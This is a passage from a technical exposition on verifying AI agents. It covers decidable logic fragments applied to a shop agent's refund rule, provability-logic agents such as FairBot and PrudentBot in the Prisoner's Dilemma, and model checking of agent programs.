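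Verification is EXPTIME-complete for such theories. The specification language can refer to the same object from one situation to the next only while some predicate still holds of that object, so it can't express, for instance, that an item may come back after the robot has shipped it.

Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues removed this restriction in *First-order μ-calculus over generic transition systems and applications to the situation calculus* (2018). They showed that verification is decidable for bounded, uniform systems even when variables range over the whole infinite domain and still refer to objects that are no longer present. The finite version then depends on the formula's variables, as in the theorem about databases.

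This result is for the μ-calculus, a branching-time logic in which a designer can define properties recursively. First-order LTL is undecidable even for bounded systems if its quantifiers can follow objects from one state to another. A formula about a single run can then compare objects from steps arbitrarily far apart, so the run can encode a Turing machine's computation even though each state contains few objects.

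The refund rule has o inside "once", so it belongs to this undecidable language. A designer can restate it in the decidable language: for every order, there is no possible run in which the agent refunds it and no manager has approved it by then.

### Agents that break the bound

A designer can often impose a bound, and De Giacomo and colleagues discuss several ways to do so. One is to block any action that would exceed the limit, as a phone blocks new photos when its memory is full. The designer must then make sure that some action can free up space, or the agent may get stuck. Another is to let actions replace objects but not add them, as in a menu with a fixed number of favourite websites. A third is to let facts expire unless something refreshes them, so that a robot forgets where an object was if it hasn't seen the object for a while.

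In the shop, expiry is safe for approvals, because an agent that forgets an approval only refuses a refund it could have paid. It isn't safe for payments, because an agent that forgets it has refunded an order may refund it again.

Agents that keep everything have no bound on the number of values in a state. Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues (2012), in *Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services*, study systems that receive new values from outside, as the shop receives new order numbers. Verification is decidable for a logic that follows only persisting objects, even if infinitely many values occur in one run, as long as the values don't accumulate without limit in a single state. A permanent ledger of refunds violates this condition, and so does an agent that adds notes to a file without ever deleting any. An agent that can interrupt any task with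 a subtask, to any depth, also needs unlimited room for its unfinished tasks.

Other agents are bounded but not uniform. If an agent may refund at most $10,000 a day, its permitted actions depend on sums of money, so swapping one amount for another can turn a permitted refund into a forbidden one. Even a ban on reusing order numbers violates one of the two conditions, because the shop must either keep every old number, which makes it unbounded, or rely on numbers that always increase, which makes it non-uniform.

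Bagheri Hariri and colleagues prove that no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether it has a bound, though they give a condition on the form of the actions that guarantees one. A particular bound is easier to check. To test a bound of 100 objects, the designer can block every action that would exceed it, which makes the system bounded, and then verify that the block never takes effect. If the block does take effect, the designer can raise the bound and try again. This search ends if and only if the system has a bound.

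## Decidable fragments of predicate logic

A designer can limit the form of the formulas instead of the domain. Logicians have found many fragments of predicate logic for which satisfiability is decidable. Most have the finite model property, meaning every satisfiable formula is true in some situation with finitely many objects. This makes satisfiability decidable because a program can try to derive a contradiction from the formula while also searching for a finite situation where it is true, and one of the two searches must succeed.

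Such a fragment can't express all three of the earlier seniority requirements together (everyone has somebody more senior, nobody is senior to themselves, and anyone senior to your senior is also senior to you), because only an infinite staff satisfies them.

### "There exists" before "for all"

A formula belongs to the Bernays–Schönfinkel class if it has no function symbols and, when all its quantifiers are moved to the front, every "there exists" comes before every "for all". The last two seniority requirements belong to the class because they use only "for all". The first, ∀x ∃y senior(y, x), does not belong because its "there exists" comes after its "for all".

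If a formula of this class is true in some situation, it stays true when all objects are deleted except those the constants name and one for each "there exists". Whatever was true of all the objects is still true of those that remain, and without function symbols nothing in the formula refers to a deleted object. A satisfiable formula with three constants and two "there exists" quantifiers is therefore true in some situation with at most five objects. A program can ground the formula over five objects and pass it to a SAT solver, which is why many authors call the class EPR, for "effectively propositional".

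Grounding can make the formula exponentially longer. *Reintroducing the Second Player in EPR* (Chew, Janota and colleagues, 2026) explains that satisfiability for EPR is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME contains the problems where every yes answer has a certificate that a program can check in exponential time. The paper also defines a smaller fragment for which satisfiability is only PSPACE-complete. Roughly, if a variable occurs in several parts of a clause, it must first appear in the same position in each, after the same arguments. The rule that refunds go only to the paying card, refund_to(o, c) → paid_with(o, c), meets this condition. The requirement about your senior's senior doesn't, because the person in the middle comes second in one part and first in another.

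To put the refund rule into predicate logic without temporal operators, the designer can treat times as objects:

∀o ∀t (refund(o, t) → ∃s (s ≤ t ∧ approved(o, s)))

Here "there exists" comes last, so the rule is outside EPR. Now suppose the rule is the goal, and the designer wants to know whether a description of the shop's system entails it. The program tests whether the description is satisfiable together with the rule's negation:

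∃o ∃t (refund(o, t) ∧ ∀s (s ≤ t → ¬approved(o, s)))

This formula is in EPR, so the question is decidable if the description is in EPR too. The designer can therefore prove the refund rule within EPR but can't assume it there. For example, the designer can't use EPR to test whether the rule is consistent with the shop's other rules.

Many proofs do both. An invariant is a condition that is true at the start and that every action preserves. To show that an action preserves it, the designer assumes that the condition holds before the action and proves that it holds afterwards. The documentation of the verification tool Ivy warns about this and describes a larger decidable fragment that allows some assumptions of the form "for every x there is a y". The objects must have types, and the dependencies between types must not form a loop. "Every order has a manager" is allowed if no other formula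 leads back from managers to orders. The refund rule isn't allowed, because it leads from the time of a refund to another time.

In *Decidability Results for Fragments of First-Order Logic via a Symbolic Model Property*, Elad and Shoham (2026) proved that a fragment can remain decidable with one loop of this kind if the objects in the loop have an order and the formulas meet some further conditions. They give the example of a tree-shaped computer network in which any node that has received a value must have an ancestor that sent it. The refund rule has nearly the same form, with times in place of nodes and "approved" in place of "sent". It fits their fragment for total orders if a function names the time of each approval.

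Their fragments lack the finite model property. For example, "There is an approval, and every approval is followed by a later one" requires infinitely many times. The algorithm therefore searches for a finite description of an infinite model. In this description, a single node can stand for all the integers, and arithmetic formulas define the relations. Elad and Shoham show that every satisfiable formula has such a description. A satisfiable formula may still not be true of any trace, because a trace has a first step and a total order need not have one. "There is a refund, and every refund comes after an earlier one" is satisfiable if time has no beginning, but no trace satisfies it.

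### Datalog

Datalog is a database language whose rules derive new facts from old ones. Suppose the shop wants to know which messages influenced a refund, perhaps through several other agents and tools. Two rules define influence:

- passes_to(x, y) → influences(x, y)
- influences(x, y) ∧ passes_to(y, z) → influences(x, z)

Both are also EPR formulas, but read that way, they would be true even if everything influenced everything. Datalog takes *influences* to be the smallest relation that satisfies the rules, so x influences z exactly when there is a chain of any length from x to z.

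No first-order formula can define the property that a chain of steps leads from a to b. Suppose φ(a, b) were true exactly when such a chain exists. We can add to it the statements "there is no chain of one step", "there is no chain of two steps", and so on, each of which can be written in predicate logic. Any finite part of this list is satisfiable together with φ(a, b), because a chain can be longer than those the statements rule out. By compactness, the whole list is then satisfiable together with φ(a, b), so φ(a, b) would be true in a situation with no chain, which contradicts the assumption.

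In exchange, the conclusion of a Datalog rule must be a single atomic statement, without "or", "not" or "there exists". Datalog can't conclude that some unknown manager approved an order. In its basic form it can't define violations of the refund rule either. More facts never remove a conclusion in basic Datalog, but adding an earlier approval to a log can turn a violation into a permitted refund. Many Datalog systems therefore allow "not" in front of a relation that they have already finished computing:

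- approved(o, s) ∧ s ≤ t → cleared(o, t)
- refund(o, t) ∧ not cleared(o, t) → violation(o, t)

For fixed rules without function symbols, the time to derive all the facts grows polynomially with the size of the log. When the rules are part of the input, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, according to Chew and colleagues. Oded Shmueli proved in 1987, however, that no algorithm can decide whether two recursive Datalog programs always give the same answers. Datalog is therefore better suited to checking logs than to determining whether a new policy is stricter than the old one.

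### Two variables

The two-variable fragment allows "for all" and "there exists" in any order, but only the variables x and y. A formula may use each variable more than once. "Agent x reports to someone who reports to a manager" becomes

∃y (reports_to(x, y) ∧ ∃x (reports_to(y, x) ∧ manager(x)))

where the second x is a different person from the first. The fragment admits "everyone has somebody more senior" but not the requirement about your senior's senior, which compares three people at once.

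A formula in the two-variable fragment can relate only two objects at a time. If a shop has ten thousand orders of the same kind, a few of them can therefore meet every condition for which the formula requires the rest. Every satisfiable formula is thus true in some situation whose number of objects is at most exponential in the formula's length, and satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete. With three variables, satisfiability is undecidable.

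The refund rule has three variables, o, t and s. But Fiuk, Kieroński and Michielini (2025), in *Two-Variable Logic for Hierarchically Partitioned and Ordered Data*, show how to manage with two in such cases, by quantifying over events. In their example, an isolated process may send a message outside its container only if a privileged process has granted permission earlier. The domain contains no processes, only events, and "from the same process" is a relation between events. The refund rule becomes

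∀x (refund(x) → ∃y (before(y, x) ∧ same_order(x, y) ∧ approval(y)))

The relation *same_order* must be an equivalence relation, meaning that it divides the events into groups, one for each order. Two-variable logic can't express either this or the fact that *before* is a linear order, so both have to be built in. The resulting logic is still NEXPTIME-complete over finite traces.

If an approval must match both the order and the card, the designer can add *same_card*. Fiuk and colleagues allow any number of equivalence relations as long as they are nested, so that each one only merges groups from the one before. *Same_order* and *same_card* are not nested if one card can pay for several orders and customers can split an order between cards. But "same order and same card" is nested inside "same order", so the designer can use these two relations for all rules that compare orders alone or orders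 and cards together.

This no longer works if another rule compares cards across orders, such as "no card may receive refunds for two different orders". *Two-Variable Logic with Arbitrarily Many Successor Relations* (2026) lists the results for the case without an order on events, where two independent equivalence relations raise the complexity to doubly exponential nondeterministic time and three make the logic undecidable.

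*Two-Variable Logic on Data Words* (Bojańczyk, David and colleagues, 2010) studies logs where each event has a label, such as "refund", and one value, such as an order number. Its formulas can refer to the next event as well as to earlier and later ones, as in "the agent must notify the customer immediately after a refund". Satisfiability is decidable for these formulas, but no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time needed to decide it. Satisfiability becomes undecidable if each event has a second value, such as a card number.

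### Guards

The guarded fragment allows any number of variables but restricts each quantifier. "For all" must have the form ∀x (guard → ψ) and "there exists" the form ∃x (guard ∧ ψ), where x may be several variables and the guard is an atomic formula that contains all the free variables of ψ. (A quantifier needs no guard if ψ has only one free variable.) For example,

∀o ∀c (refund_to(o, c) → ∃m approved_by(m, o, c))

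requires every refund of an order to a card to have a manager who approved that order for that card. It is outside the two-variable fragment but inside this one.

Guards help because they let a formula compare objects only if some relation already connects them. An algorithm can split any situation that satisfies the formula into small groups of connected objects, rearrange the groups as a tree, and search the tree branch by branch. Satisfiability for the guarded fragment is 2EXPTIME-complete, or EXPTIME-complete if predicates have at most some fixed number of places.

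Suppose an agent g may refund an order o only if a manager in charge of o has authorised g:

∀g ∀o (refunds(g, o) → ∃m (authorised(m, g) ∧ in_charge(m, o)))

No atom contains g, o and m together, so "there exists" has no guard. Fiuk (2026), in *The Guarded Fragment with Nested Equivalences*, discusses a document-access rule with the same structure and adds a dummy guard, which here would be *link(g, o, m)*. If the original rule is satisfiable, so is the new one, because *link* can be true of all triples. The same trick provides a guard for the version of the refund rule that treats times as objects.

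The guarded fragment doesn't provide an order on times, because it can't express that if s is earlier than t and t is earlier than u, then s is earlier than u. *Guarded Fragments Meet Dynamic Logic* (Bednarczyk and Kieroński, 2025) extends the fragment with guards that describe a path made of several relations, which can express "earlier than", "same order" and combinations of them. Satisfiability is still 2EXPTIME-complete. The event version of the refund rule fits this extended fragment with the single guard "earlier and for the same order", and the designer can add "and for the same card".

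These special relations may occur only in guards, so no formula can require that, of any two events, one comes before the other. If the algorithm finds the shop's rules inconsistent, no trace can satisfy them. But rules it finds consistent may also have no trace, because they may be satisfiable only when some events are unordered.

Fiuk allows equivalence relations outside guards, as in "whoever authorises an agent must work in the same branch". Two independent relations make the logic undecidable. If the formulas don't use equality, the logic remains decidable with any number of nested relations, but each further relation adds another exponential to the running time. With equality, a single relation makes the logic undecidable.

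Some rules fit neither the two-variable nor the guarded fragment, such as "for every order and every manager there is a form on which that manager can approve that order". *The Triguarded Fragment* (Kieroński, Rudolph and Šimkus, 2026) combines the two fragments by requiring guards only where a quantified formula has three or more free variables. The resulting fragment contains both, apart from some uses of equality, and is decidable in nondeterministic doubly exponential time. Unrestricted equality makes it undecidable, although both original fragments remain decidable with equality.

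### Description logics

Description logics are languages for classes of objects and two-place relations between them. Designers use them for large catalogues of terms, in medicine for example. A description logic can express the refund rule without time as

RefundedOrder ⊑ ∃approvedBy.Manager

or "every refunded order has a manager who approved it". Logics that can also relate relations to one another can match the card, with refundTo ⊑ approvedFor: whenever the agent refunds an order to a card, there is an approval of that order for that card.

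Most description logics translate into the two-variable fragment, the guarded fragment or both, which explains why they are decidable. Because their predicates have at most two places, testing consistency takes exponential time for many standard description logics. They can't require that a manager in charge of the order has authorised the agent, because this connects the manager, the order and the agent in a triangle. Fiuk proposes an extra form of axiom for such rules and shows that a logic with it is still decidable.

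### One free variable under a temporal operator

Ian Hodkinson, Frank Wolter and Michael Zakharyaschev introduced the monodic fragment of first-order temporal logic in 2000. A formula is monodic if every part of it that begins with a temporal operator has at most one free variable. The refund rule

always, for all o, (refund(o) → once approved(o))

is monodic because "once approved(o)" has only o free. If the approval must match the card as well, the rule becomes

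always, for all o and all c, (refund_to(o, c) → once approved(o, c))

and "once approved(o, c)" has two free variables, so the rule is no longer monodic. The restriction applies only to free variables. Artale and colleagues give the monodic example that every reviewer will reach a moment after which all the submissions they review will eventually get an evaluation. It relates reviewers to submissions, but each temporal operator applies to a formula about one reviewer or one submission.

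With one free variable, an algorithm only needs to track kinds of objects, such as "refunded now, approved earlier". A formula has finitely many kinds, so the algorithm can record which occur at each step and check that every object can pass from its current kind to some kind at the next step. With two free variables, a formula can carry a relation between two objects from one step to another, which is enough to encode a computation. *Monodic temporal resolution* notes that, without the monodic restriction, validity isn't even semi-decidable for formulas with two variables and only one-place predicates.

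The monodic restriction doesn't make the logic decidable by itself, because every formula without temporal operators is monodic. The first-order part must also belong to a decidable fragment. *Efficient First-Order Temporal Logic for Infinite-State Systems* lists the guarded fragment, the two-variable fragment, and formulas with only one-place predicates as suitable. According to abstracts collected on Imperial College London's *Monodic fragments of predicate temporal logic*, satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete with one or two variables or with only one-place predicates, and 2EXPTIME-complete for the guarded version. Artale and colleagues show that the EXPSPACE results also apply to finite traces, and that the complexity falls to NEXPTIME if the designer sets a maximum number of steps.

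Belardinelli and Lomuscio apply the same restriction to operators for knowledge. "For every order, the agent knows that someone approved it" is monodic, since only the order is free after "knows". "For every order, there is someone whom the agent knows to have approved it" isn't, because both the order and the person are free. Both sentences would be monodic if they were about a single named order. Belardinelli and Lomuscio give complete axiomatisations for several such logics of knowledge and time, but don't prove them decidable.

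The next table shows where the refund rule falls as an assumption, first when the approval must match only the order, and then when it must also match the card.

| Fragment | Satisfiability | Order | Order and card |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPR, times as objects | NEXPTIME-complete | no, only as a goal | no, only as a goal |
| Two variables, events in a finite trace, nested equivalences | NEXPTIME-complete | yes | yes, if no rule compares cards across orders |
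| Guarded, with paths as guards | 2EXPTIME-complete | yes, but events may be unordered | yes, but events may be unordered |
| Description logics with relations between relations | EXPTIME-complete for many | only without time | only without time |
| Monodic, one variable | EXPSPACE-complete | yes | no |

### When a small change takes a rule out of the fragment

Designers might object that these boundaries have little to do with a shop's needs. Adding the card to the refund rule seems a minor change, but it makes the rule non-monodic. Another example is "the agent never refunds two orders at the same step", which needs a quantifier for "some other order". Adding this quantifier to the two-variable fragment doesn't raise its complexity, but *Undecidable propositional bimodal logics and one-variable first-order linear temporal logics with counting* (2014) shows that adding it to the decidable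 one-variable temporal fragment makes satisfiability undecidable for most kinds of timeline.

The objection is correct, but unrestricted predicate logic has a worse form of the same problem. According to Ivy's documentation, the solver it uses may run forever on a small formula outside the decidable fragment, or after a slight change in wording, without giving the designer an explanation. A program can easily check whether a formula belongs to a fragment, because that depends only on the formula's form. Ivy builds a graph of how the terms in a formula can generate new terms. Ivy's *recovering decidability* explains that if the graph contains a dangerous loop, the tool does not check the condition and lists the terms responsible. It also suggests remedies, such as replacing functions with relations or hiding a troublesome function in a separate module.

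For the refund rule, the loop runs from times to times. The designer can remove it by dropping times altogether and letting the system keep a relation *approved_so_far*, to which each approval adds an order. The invariant is then

∀o (refunded(o) → approved_so_far(o))

which is in EPR both as an assumption and as a goal. Adding the card makes no difference here, since *approved_so_far(o, c)* needs only one more "for all". But the proof now depends on the system updating the relation correctly. If an approval of order A also added order B, the invariant could be true while the agent refunded B without approval.

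A similar change makes the rule about orders and cards monodic. The designer can introduce refund requests as objects, each with one order and one card, and write "always, for every request r, if the agent pays r, then a manager once approved r", which has only r free under "once". This rule is equivalent to the original only if a request keeps the same order and card after its approval. The monodic specification cannot express that condition, because "if r is for order o, then r is always for order o" has two free variables under "always", so the shop has to enforce it in its database.

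Some rules have no equivalent in a given fragment, so a tool cannot always suggest a rewriting. For example, the requirement about your senior's senior has no equivalent in the guarded fragment. Even when an equivalent exists, fitting a complex system into a fragment can take considerable work, as Elad and Shoham acknowledge.

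## Agents that act on proofs about each other

Suppose two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and each can read the other's source code first. Each program either cooperates or defects. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is worth an extra point whatever the other player does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect. Access to source code changes this, because a program can make its choice depend on what the other program will do.

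In the 1980s J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each proposed a program that cooperates exactly when its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and no opponent can exploit them. But *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) points out that Howard's and McAfee's versions would defect against each other, because Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his in the language of recursion theory. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, since two simulators would simulate each other forever.

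*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies agents that cooperate if they can prove certain statements about their opponents. It defines these agents in a decidable propositional logic, so an algorithm can compute the outcome of any match between two of them.

### The logic of "it is provable that"

The agents look for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. Numbers can encode formulas, programs and proofs, so PA can express statements about its own proofs. The formula □φ means "PA proves φ" and ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove ¬□⊥ unless it is inconsistent.

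Provability logic, or GL (after Gödel and Löb), is propositional logic with the operator □. Besides the propositional tautologies it has two axioms:

- □(p → q) → (□p → □q)
- □(□p → p) → □p

GL's rules let us infer q from p and p → q, and □p once we have proved p. In 1976 Robert Solovay showed that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's atomic propositions with arithmetical sentences. PA is undecidable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists GL as PSPACE-complete, the same as LTL.

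In logics of knowledge, □p → p is usually an axiom, because nobody can know a falsehood. GL doesn't have this axiom. Anyone who trusts PA believes that whatever it proves is true, but Löb's theorem (1955) shows that PA itself can prove □φ → φ only when it also proves φ.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → φ. Assume that PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA also proves each of the following:

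1. □L → (□□L → □φ), from the definition of L and the first axiom.
2. □L → □□L, because PA can verify that a given proof is correct.
3. □L → φ, from the first two lines and the assumption.
4. L, because line 3 is equivalent to L.
5. □L, because PA has just proved L.
6. φ, from lines 3 and 5.

### Two FairBots

FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Writing X(Y) for "X cooperates with Y", we can define it by

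FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)

If PA proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate back.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. This is counterintuitive because it seems that neither can go first, so both searches should fail and both agents should defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists were asked a version of this question, and all of them got it wrong at first.

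Let FB₁ and FB₂ be two FairBots with different code, A the statement FB₁(FB₂) and B the statement FB₂(FB₁). PA proves each of these lines:

1. □B → A and □A → B, by the definition of FairBot.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves that both FairBots cooperate. Each one finds the proof that the other cooperates, and so both do cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result. The argument uses only the fact that each program meets the definition of FairBot, so the two can be written in different programming languages and can even search for proofs in different formal systems.

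The result depends on which action requires a proof. If two agents each defect exactly when PA proves that the other defects, replacing "cooperates" with "defects" in the five lines gives a proof that both defect.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gives up a point for nothing. To avoid this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if two conditions hold:

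- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom ¬□⊥, which means that PA is consistent. (PA+2 adds that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.) As a formula, the definition is

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB))

Against DefectBot, the first condition fails unless PA proves a falsehood, so PrudentBot defects. Against CooperateBot, the second condition fails for a similar reason, so PrudentBot defects again, this time gaining a point.

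Against FairBot, start with the second condition. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, which PA does only if it is inconsistent. FB(DB) is therefore equivalent to □⊥, and the second condition becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥), which is true because the formula in the brackets is a tautology. This leaves

PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB) and FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB)

which is the same circle as with two FairBots, so PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate. PB(DB) is also equivalent to □⊥, and by the same reasoning PrudentBot cooperates with itself.

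PrudentBot's second condition needs the stronger system PA+1. PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because it would then prove its own consistency. A PrudentBot that used PA for both conditions would therefore defect against FairBot and against itself.

An agent that provably cooperates with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot needs a formula that mentions a third program, such as DefectBot. If the formula mentions only how the opponent treats the agent, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The formula then can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so the agent cooperates with both.

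### Computing the outcome of any match

Barasz and colleagues call agents of this kind modal agents. A modal agent's formula can include statements about how the opponent treats the agent itself and each of a finite list of simpler modal agents, and every such statement must be inside a box. FairBot has an empty list, and PrudentBot's list contains only DefectBot.

The definitions of two opponents refer to each other, so a match gives a set of equations. Without boxes, an equation can have several solutions, as p ↔ p does, or none, as with p ↔ ¬p. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that if every occurrence of p on the right is inside a box, there is exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. For p ↔ □p the solution is "true", and for p ↔ ¬□p it is ¬□⊥.

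Uniqueness can also show that two definitions describe the same agent. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* proposes an agent that cooperates exactly when PA proves "if this agent provably cooperates, its opponent cooperates". If a means that the agent cooperates and b means that its opponent does, the definition is a ↔ □(□a → b). By the second axiom of GL, □b is a solution for a, and since the solution is unique, the agent is FairBot.

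The algorithm for computing a match evaluates the equations in a series of possible worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The formula □φ is true in a world if φ is true in every lower-numbered world.

1. Write down the equations for the match and for any side matches they mention, such as FairBot against DefectBot.
2. In world 0, count every boxed formula as true, since there are no lower worlds. Work out each agent's choice.
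3. In each later world, count a boxed formula as true if its content was true in all the worlds so far, and work out the choices again.
4. Stop when all the boxed formulas have the same values as in the world before. The choices in that world are the outcome.

*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* gives the reason why the values settle: a boxed formula can change only once, from true to false. Once two neighbouring worlds agree on all the boxed formulas, every later world agrees too, so a match with ten boxed formulas settles by world 10 at the latest. Here are the results for the matches above (C for cooperate, D for defect):

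| Agent and opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D |

In the last row, the choice is the same in worlds 0 and 1, but the algorithm continues because □⊥ has changed from true to false.

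The low-numbered worlds represent situations in which PA, or PA with a few consistency axioms, is inconsistent. These theories are consistent, so only the final value gives the actual outcome. The table also shows how strong a theory must be to prove the result. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA+2 proves that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

Deciding an arbitrary formula of GL can take exponential time with known methods, but matches are much easier to compute. Their equations determine every atomic proposition, so a single series of worlds is enough, and its length is at most the number of boxed formulas plus two. *A primer on provability logic* reports that a program written by two of the paper's authors computed matches efficiently enough to verify the paper's examples.

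### Opponents outside the list

A modal agent can test its opponent only against the programs on its finite list. It can't test whether the opponent is unexploitable, which would require a quantifier over all programs Z:

∀Z (Y(Z) → Z(Y))

Barasz and colleagues give the example of an agent that cooperates with Y exactly when some formal system proves both that Y is unexploitable and that Y cooperates with the agent. They leave open whether there is a tractable way to study such agents.

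Even among modal agents, none does best against every opponent. TrollBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. To get TrollBot's cooperation, an agent must let DefectBot exploit it.

WaitFairBot is another family of agents, which behave like FairBot after a delay. The version with delay K defects against every opponent up to world K of the algorithm. If K is large enough, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot, because the modal agent's choice has already settled on defection by world K.

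*Infinite modal combat* considers agents that refer to infinitely many others. The results for finitely many carry over to some infinite families, but they fail in the most general case.

### Vardanyan's theorem

Predicate provability logic has both the box and quantifiers over numbers, which can encode programs. A formula is a law of this logic if PA proves every sentence that results from putting arithmetical formulas for its predicates. For example,

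□∀x P(x) → ∀x □P(x)

is a law, because a proof that all numbers have a property yields a proof for each number. The converse is not a law. Let P(x) mean "x does not encode a proof of a contradiction". If PA is consistent, it can prove this of each number separately, but it can't prove the general statement, which amounts to its own consistency.

In 1986 Valery Vardanyan proved that these laws can't be axiomatised, although Solovay's theorem had given logicians hope that they could be too. The set of laws is Π⁰₂-complete, which means that deciding whether a formula is a law is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program halts on every input. The set isn't even semi-decidable, so no system of axioms and rules can generate exactly the laws. *An Escape from Vardanyan's Theorem* (de Almeida Borges and Joosten, 2021) recounts that Vann McGee proved the same result independently. Vardanyan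 later showed that it holds even for formulas with a single one-place predicate and no box inside another box. Albert Visser and Maartje de Jonge extended it from PA to most other theories of arithmetic.

For agents specified in a richer language, this means that every sound proof system misses some general laws about what they can prove. The obvious way of adding quantifiers to GL also loses the fixed-point property, so the equations for a match may have no solution in the language, and the algorithm above no longer applies.

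Vardanyan's theorem concerns laws that hold whatever the predicates mean, whereas the outcome of a match depends on two particular programs, so the theorem doesn't make every match unpredictable. Two FairBots, for example, still cooperate, by the same proof. But if agents can use arithmetic freely, a designer can define one that cooperates exactly when a given machine halts. No algorithm can then compute the outcome of every match, even if the opponent is always CooperateBot.

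Some fragments with quantifiers are decidable. One allows only a single variable. Another, which de Almeida Borges and Joosten studied, allows any number of variables but builds formulas only with "and", "for all" and "it is consistent that". This second fragment lacks "not" and the box, which PrudentBot's definition uses.

### Proofs of limited length

GL cannot express the length of a proof either. If there is no proof that the opponent cooperates, a FairBot that searches through all proofs never stops, so it never defects. *Modal combat* avoids the problem by giving the agents a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any program halts.

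A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Critch studied a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters. The laws of GL then have to account for proof length. For example, if p → q has a proof of length a and p has one of length b, then q has one of length a + b + c, where c is a constant.

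Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, and a computable function f that grows fast enough. If PA proves

∀k (□_f(k) p(k) → p(k))

then there is some threshold above which PA proves p(k) for every k. It follows that two bounded FairBots cooperate if their limits are large enough. They can have different code and different limits, provided that each allows for longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer.

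This theorem shows that cooperation doesn't require unlimited searches, but the searches may still be far too long to carry out. LaVictoire and colleagues mention this possibility for bounded agents in general, and add that perfectly reliable exchange of source code is also artificial. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the FairBot result a proof of concept.

The bounded theorem also quantifies over k, so it belongs to first-order arithmetic, not GL. The algorithm for modal agents therefore can't settle bounded matches, and some have been hard to settle by other means. One is between the bounded FairBot, known as DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), and CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. When proof length is unlimited, the algorithm finds in three worlds that FairBot defects and its opponent cooperates. The bounded match was an open problem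 until *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved it with a transposition argument, with the proof checked in Lean.

DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other. If the proof system treats the two words alike, the swap also turns any proof that CupodBot cooperates into an equally long proof that DupocBot defects. So if both programs have the same limit on proof length, either both find their proofs or neither does. If both did, CupodBot would defect despite DupocBot's proof that CupodBot cooperates, which is impossible if the system proves only truths. Neither therefore finds a proof, so DupocBot defects, and CupodBot cooperates and gets nothing.

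## The cost of verification in practice

The proofs about FairBot concern programs a few lines long. Verifying a working agent takes human labour and computer time, and the choice of logic affects how much of each. With propositional logic, the designer has to reduce the agent to a manageable list of yes-or-no facts. With predicate logic, someone has to find a proof, though language models have recently much reduced the work this takes. In either logic, verification shows only that the agent meets its specification, which may itself be wrong.

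### Model checking agent programs

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) model checks BDI agents that control a search robot, a group of satellites and a car. It verifies only the part of each system that makes decisions. Whether a car crashes depends on its brakes and on other drivers, so the paper instead checks that the agent never accelerates unless it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front.

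The model checker AJPF runs the agent's actual program. Each time the agent acts, AJPF explores what happens under each combination of the inputs the designer listed.

The properties are propositional, so an atom can represent the robot's belief that it is in square (0,1), but it can't contain a variable. In one property, Dennis and colleagues write that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has visited each square "for all squares". This phrase is shorthand for a list with one part per square, which makes nine parts on their three-by-three grid. A ten-by-ten grid would need a hundred parts, and the property would have to be checked again.

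The satellite software was a harder test because its programmers had not planned for verification. These are some of the results, from a laptop with two cores:

| What the checker explored | Yes-or-no inputs | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no faults | 2 | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, one thruster may fail | 4 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
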